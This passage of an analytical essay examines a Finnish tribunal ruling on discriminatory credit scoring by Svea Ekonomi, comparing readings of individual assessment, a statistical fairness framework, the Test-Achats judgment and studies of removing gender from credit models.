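The Tribunal's reasoning offers support for both readings. According to MTV Uutiset, the Tribunal objected to a statistical method based essentially on prohibited grounds. But the passage that Sargeant and Magnusson quote contrasts assessing an individual with using models built from "the behaviour and characteristics of others", which could include behaviour unrelated to any protected ground.

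The order of the Tribunal's reasoning favours the narrow reading. The Tribunal defined a creditworthiness investigation only when it considered whether section 11 of the Non-Discrimination Act excused the lender, and a lender that has treated nobody less favourably on a protected ground needs no excuse under that Act. Sargeant and Magnusson note that UK equality law would let an algorithm refuse a loan because the applicant has an Android phone rather than an iPhone. Finnish equality law would probably also allow refusals based on the applicant's phone or web browser.

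Individual assessment is therefore best understood as a condition of the defence. The broader duty now comes from credit law, in Article 18 of the European Union's Consumer Credit Directive. That article requires financial information in proportion to the nature, duration, value and risks of the credit. A lender may ask for less information for a small online purchase than for a car loan, but it must still ask for some.

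AlgorithmWatch reads the ruling broadly, concluding that lenders may use only scores that take an applicant's credit history into account, unless the applicant has none. This is probably too generous to lenders in one respect, because a lender could comply by adding a few points for a clean payment record, and a man with a clean record might still be rejected because of his sex. The Finnish applicant was refused credit despite his own clean record.

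### The lender's reply

Svea Ekonomi's country manager, Väre, defended the score as one part of an overall assessment and as common industry practice. According to the Ombudsman's statement to Equinet, the company also gave economic reasons for its procedure.

A better defence than Väre's starts from how little time and information a lender has when deciding whether to finance a small online purchase. A clean credit record shows only that the applicant has not defaulted so far, which is also true of someone who has never borrowed. Statistics about similar people are then better than a guess. Without them, the lender might refuse everyone with a short credit history or charge all its customers more.

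The industry still makes this argument. *Soo kui demograafilise tunnuse kasutamise lubatavus krediidiriski hindamisel* (2026), an opinion by Estonia's equality commissioner, Christian Veske, concerns a firm that sells credit scores to lenders. Its models draw heavily on past payment defaults, debt enforcement and credit enquiries, but some also use gender and age. The firm said it kept only variables with a statistically significant link to default, and that gender and age reduced errors in both directions. It also pointed out that the lenders buying its scores had to assess each applicant themselves.

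The Estonian commissioner rejected this defence without citing the Finnish ruling. He reasoned that the score affects people's access to credit even though the firm makes no lending decisions, and that Estonian law does not allow gender as an input. He asked lenders to stop using it.

The two readings of the Finnish ruling need to be kept separate because they lead to different results for the Estonian score. A ban on decisions based solely on other people's behaviour would not cover that score, which also draws on the applicant's own conduct, but a ban on scoring by protected grounds would. Even if the lender makes an overall assessment, a man can still complain that he lost points because of his sex.

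Svea Ekonomi's position was weaker than the Estonian firm's because it had never asked for the applicant's income and so had little to assess. Its economic argument explains why a lender would want cheap data, but not why the company could not ask about income on the application form.

### Why financial data also depend on other borrowers

Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, credit the statistician David Hand with a serious objection to the broad reading. The law calls for an individual approach, but nobody can estimate a probability from a single person. An applicant's income and payment history predict repayment only because earlier borrowers with similar incomes and histories repaid at certain rates. Even the Tribunal's list of proper factors includes the type of employment contract, which presumably matters because people on temporary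 contracts are, as a group, more likely to lose their income.

So the Tribunal cannot have meant to forbid all inference from groups. It is more defensible to distinguish between using statistics to interpret what the lender knows about an applicant's finances and using them instead of finding out about those finances. Svea Ekonomi's score gave two men of the same age, language and neighbourhood the same points even if one earned three times as much as the other.

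To show the problem with judging applicants by group statistics, Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a postcode where 80% of residents pay their bills late. A bank that refuses everyone there misjudges the 20% who pay on time, even if the statistic is accurate for the postcode.

Asking about income and debts should help the bank find many of the 200, though it would not remove all these errors, since some people with good incomes pay late. The case for individual assessment is therefore strongest where better information is easy to get, and weaker for applicants with little financial history. This fits the Tribunal's remark that age might be relevant for young people with a limited credit history.

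### Sargeant and Magnusson's framework

Sargeant and Magnusson try to state these distinctions mathematically. In their notation, x is what the lender knows about an applicant and y is the outcome, such as default. A model estimates the probability of default, p̂(y|x), and the lender grants credit if the estimate is low enough.

They divide the information in x into three kinds:

- **Legitimate variables (xₗ)** are relevant to repayment, and the law permits their use. Income and debts are examples.
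- **Non-legitimate variables (xₙ)** would add nothing to the prediction if the lender had the right data. Hair length may correlate with gender, but it has no plausible effect on whether someone repays a loan.
- **Protected variables (xₚ)** are ones that discrimination law bars, even if they might help to predict default.

Whether a variable is legitimate to use can depend on the context. A postcode is legitimate for pricing flood insurance, because it gives information about the terrain, but not for choosing university students.

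The "true data-generating process" is the real process, never fully known, by which people's circumstances lead them to repay or default. It gives each applicant a true probability of default, p(y|xᵗʳᵘᵉ), which depends on all the relevant facts, including ones the lender never sees. Some uncertainty would remain even then, because chance events also affect repayment. The model's estimation error for an applicant is the difference between the two probabilities:

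ε = p̂(y|x) − p(y|xᵗʳᵘᵉ)

Sargeant and Magnusson hold the modeller responsible for this error, but not for the element of chance.

They then compare two standards of fairness. Conditional statistical parity requires that

E[p̂(y|x) | xₗ, xₚ] = E[p̂(y|x) | xₗ]

where E means the average. In words, among people with the same legitimate characteristics, the average predicted risk should not depend on the protected group. Their own proposal, conditional estimation parity, puts the error in place of the prediction:

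E[ε | xₗ, xₚ] = E[ε | xₗ]

Among comparable people, the model should not overestimate one group's risk more than another's. The error is the prediction minus the true risk, so the gap in errors between groups equals the gap in predictions minus the gap in true risks. The two standards are therefore the same when comparable members of each group are equally risky.

They diverge when the groups differ in default risk. In an invented example, equal numbers of men and women with the same income and debts apply for credit. The true default risk is 6% for the men and 4% for the women.

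| Model (invented) | Predicted risk for men | Predicted risk for women | Conditional statistical parity | Conditional estimation parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses gender accurately | 6% | 4% | No | Yes |
| Ignores gender | 5% | 5% | Yes | No |
| Exaggerates the difference | 9% | 3% | No | No |

The model that ignores gender predicts the same risk for everyone, but it overestimates the women's risk by one percentage point and underestimates the men's by the same amount.

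Applying this to the Finnish case, Sargeant and Magnusson accept that assessing creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but they fault the model's four inputs, classifying all of them as non-legitimate in this case. Most were protected attributes, so the model was more or less p̂(y|xₚ), an estimate of the outcome based on protected attributes. It also left out the legitimate variables that the Tribunal listed.

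They also find that the score failed both standards. The Ombudsman's evidence, they say, showed that the score ranked Finnish and Swedish speakers differently even after controlling for legitimate variables, which violates conditional statistical parity. The Tribunal had concluded that there should be no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between the two groups. From this they infer that the gap in scores was estimation error, which also violates conditional estimation parity.

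### What the ruling can show about prediction

This account is weakest on gender. Sargeant and Magnusson reason that, because the law prohibits gender as a factor, the Tribunal considered that it should not be part of the true data-generating process. But a ban on using a variable is not evidence that the variable fails to predict, and by their own definitions gender belongs with the protected variables.

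The known facts do not settle whether a borrower's sex predicts repayment. Men in Finland had bad credit records more often than women, but that difference might disappear among people with the same income and debts. Only repayment data could show whether it does.

Conditional estimation parity has a problem as a legal standard, because a finding of direct discrimination does not depend on whether a gap between groups reflects a real difference or a poor model. In the invented example, the model that uses gender accurately meets the standard but discriminates directly against men, while the model that ignores gender avoids direct discrimination but fails the standard. The measure may help more with indirect discrimination, where a court has to ask what the gap reflects.

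The inference about language has a similar flaw. The claim that there *should* be no legitimate difference between Finnish and Swedish speakers is a judgement about what a lender may rely on, and it does not show that the two groups repaid at the same rate. To estimate the error, a researcher would need scores and repayment outcomes for speakers of both languages, along with their incomes and debts. The published accounts of the case contain no such data. They report how the lender awarded points, which groups had more bad credit records and what would have changed this applicant's result.

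Better records would solve only part of the problem. Nobody observes a person's true probability of default, as Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge, or learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

The finding on conditional statistical parity is more secure, since it follows largely from how the score worked. Finnish speakers got fewer points for language whatever their income, so a gap would remain unless the other inputs cancelled it out. The framework is useful as a list of what a careful lender should check. It also shows that the lender in the ruling ignored relevant information, but it cannot show how wrong the scores were.

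### What *Test-Achats* decided about sex and statistics

The insurance case behind the rule against using gender concerned the EU's 2004 directive on sex equality in goods and services. The directive required insurers to stop charging men and women different premiums in new contracts. Article 5(2) let member states make an exception where sex was a determining risk factor and accurate statistics supported the difference. Belgium used the exception for life insurance. A consumer organisation, Test-Achats, and two individuals challenged the Belgian law.

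In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*, decided on 1 March 2011, the EU Court of Justice declared the exception invalid from 21 December 2012. The Council of the EU had argued that men and women might not be in comparable situations, because insurers classify risks statistically and those risks may differ between the sexes. The Court reasoned that the legislature had treated men and women as comparable by making equal premiums the directive's purpose, and that an exception without a time limit worked against that purpose.

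This argument was fairly narrow. The Court did not find the insurers' statistics inaccurate or decide whether companies may judge people by group averages in general.

Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court, went further in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2010). She accepted that insurers may assess groups instead of, or as well as, individuals, because exact predictions about one person are difficult or impossible. But she thought they could not use sex as "a kind of substitute criterion" for things that affect risk more directly, such as work, diet and exercise, even though those are harder to record and verify. She compared sex with race and ethnic origin, which a person also cannot influence, and noted that age, unlike sex, changes naturally. The Finnish Tribunal was likewise stricter about gender than about age.

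*Test-Achats* bears on credit only indirectly. Article 5 concerns premiums and benefits in "insurance and related financial services", and a refusal to lend is not obviously a premium or a benefit. A rejected borrower can instead rely on Article 4 of the directive, which prohibits direct sex discrimination more generally. The judgment matters mainly because it weakens the statistical defence. The Court struck down the exception for insurers, who depend heavily on group predictions, even where their data were accurate. A lender can ask about income and debts, so it would find the use of sex harder to defend.

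*When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), a paper on gender bias in decision models, similarly concludes from the judgment that a guess based on group rates can be well calibrated and still give no lawful basis for treating one person differently. Neither the Court nor Kokott supports a ban on group statistics as such, so the case fits the narrow reading of the Finnish ruling better than the broad one.

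### Who gains when lenders remove gender

Removing gender from a credit score changes who gets credit and may disadvantage women. Andreeva and Matuszyk studied 79,386 car loans that a large bank in an EU country issued between 2003 and 2009. Women held about 27% of them. The bank counted borrowers as bad if they missed two consecutive monthly payments, which 1.8% of the men and 1.3% of the women did.

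The researchers used logistic regression, the standard method in credit scoring, to build models from 80% of the loans and kept the rest for testing. Their models included income, occupation, marital status, time in employment and details of the car and the loan. In the model that also included gender, the odds of default for a woman were about 37% lower than for an otherwise similar man.

Yet leaving gender out hardly affected accuracy. Andreeva and Matuszyk measured accuracy as the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. On the test loans, this was 0.890 with or without gender. Other variables, especially marital status, income and occupation, carried some of the same information. Removing those three as well lowered the figure to 0.881, a small but statistically significant loss.

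The effect on borrowers was larger. The researchers simulated lending decisions for unmarried customers, since husbands often apply on behalf of married couples. If the bank refused 60% of these customers, it would turn away 71% of the men and 45% of the women using the model with gender, and 65% of the men and 54% of the women using the model without it.

Andreeva and Matuszyk call this an unintended consequence of equality law, because safer borrowers subsidise riskier ones. Their argument has some merit, but more than 98% of the men in their data did not default, so a penalty for being male falls almost entirely on men who repay. EU law protects those men too, as the Finnish complainant's case shows. The results are also limited because they come from one bank's accepted loans and so exclude the people the bank actually refused.

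*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024), a newer study, finds less of a gap after gender is removed. It tested several models on a database of retail borrowers, using measures including conditional statistical parity. Models that used gender failed the tests. Most models without it passed, although some highly non-linear machine-learning models still failed. This does not contradict the car-loan results, since a model can pass a statistical test even when approval rates for men and women differ.

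Hurlin and colleagues also looked for the variables behind the remaining fairness test failures. Giving every applicant the same value for one of them could be enough for a model to pass, with little loss of predictive performance. A lender may therefore be able to reduce a gap between men and women without giving applicants different points for their gender.

Svea Ekonomi's score was much cruder than these models. Without gender, it would have used only age, language and residence, which are weak predictors of gender. Removing gender would therefore probably have brought men's and women's scores closer together than it did in the car-loan study. It might also have reduced accuracy more, because the lender had no data on income or occupation to make up for the loss.
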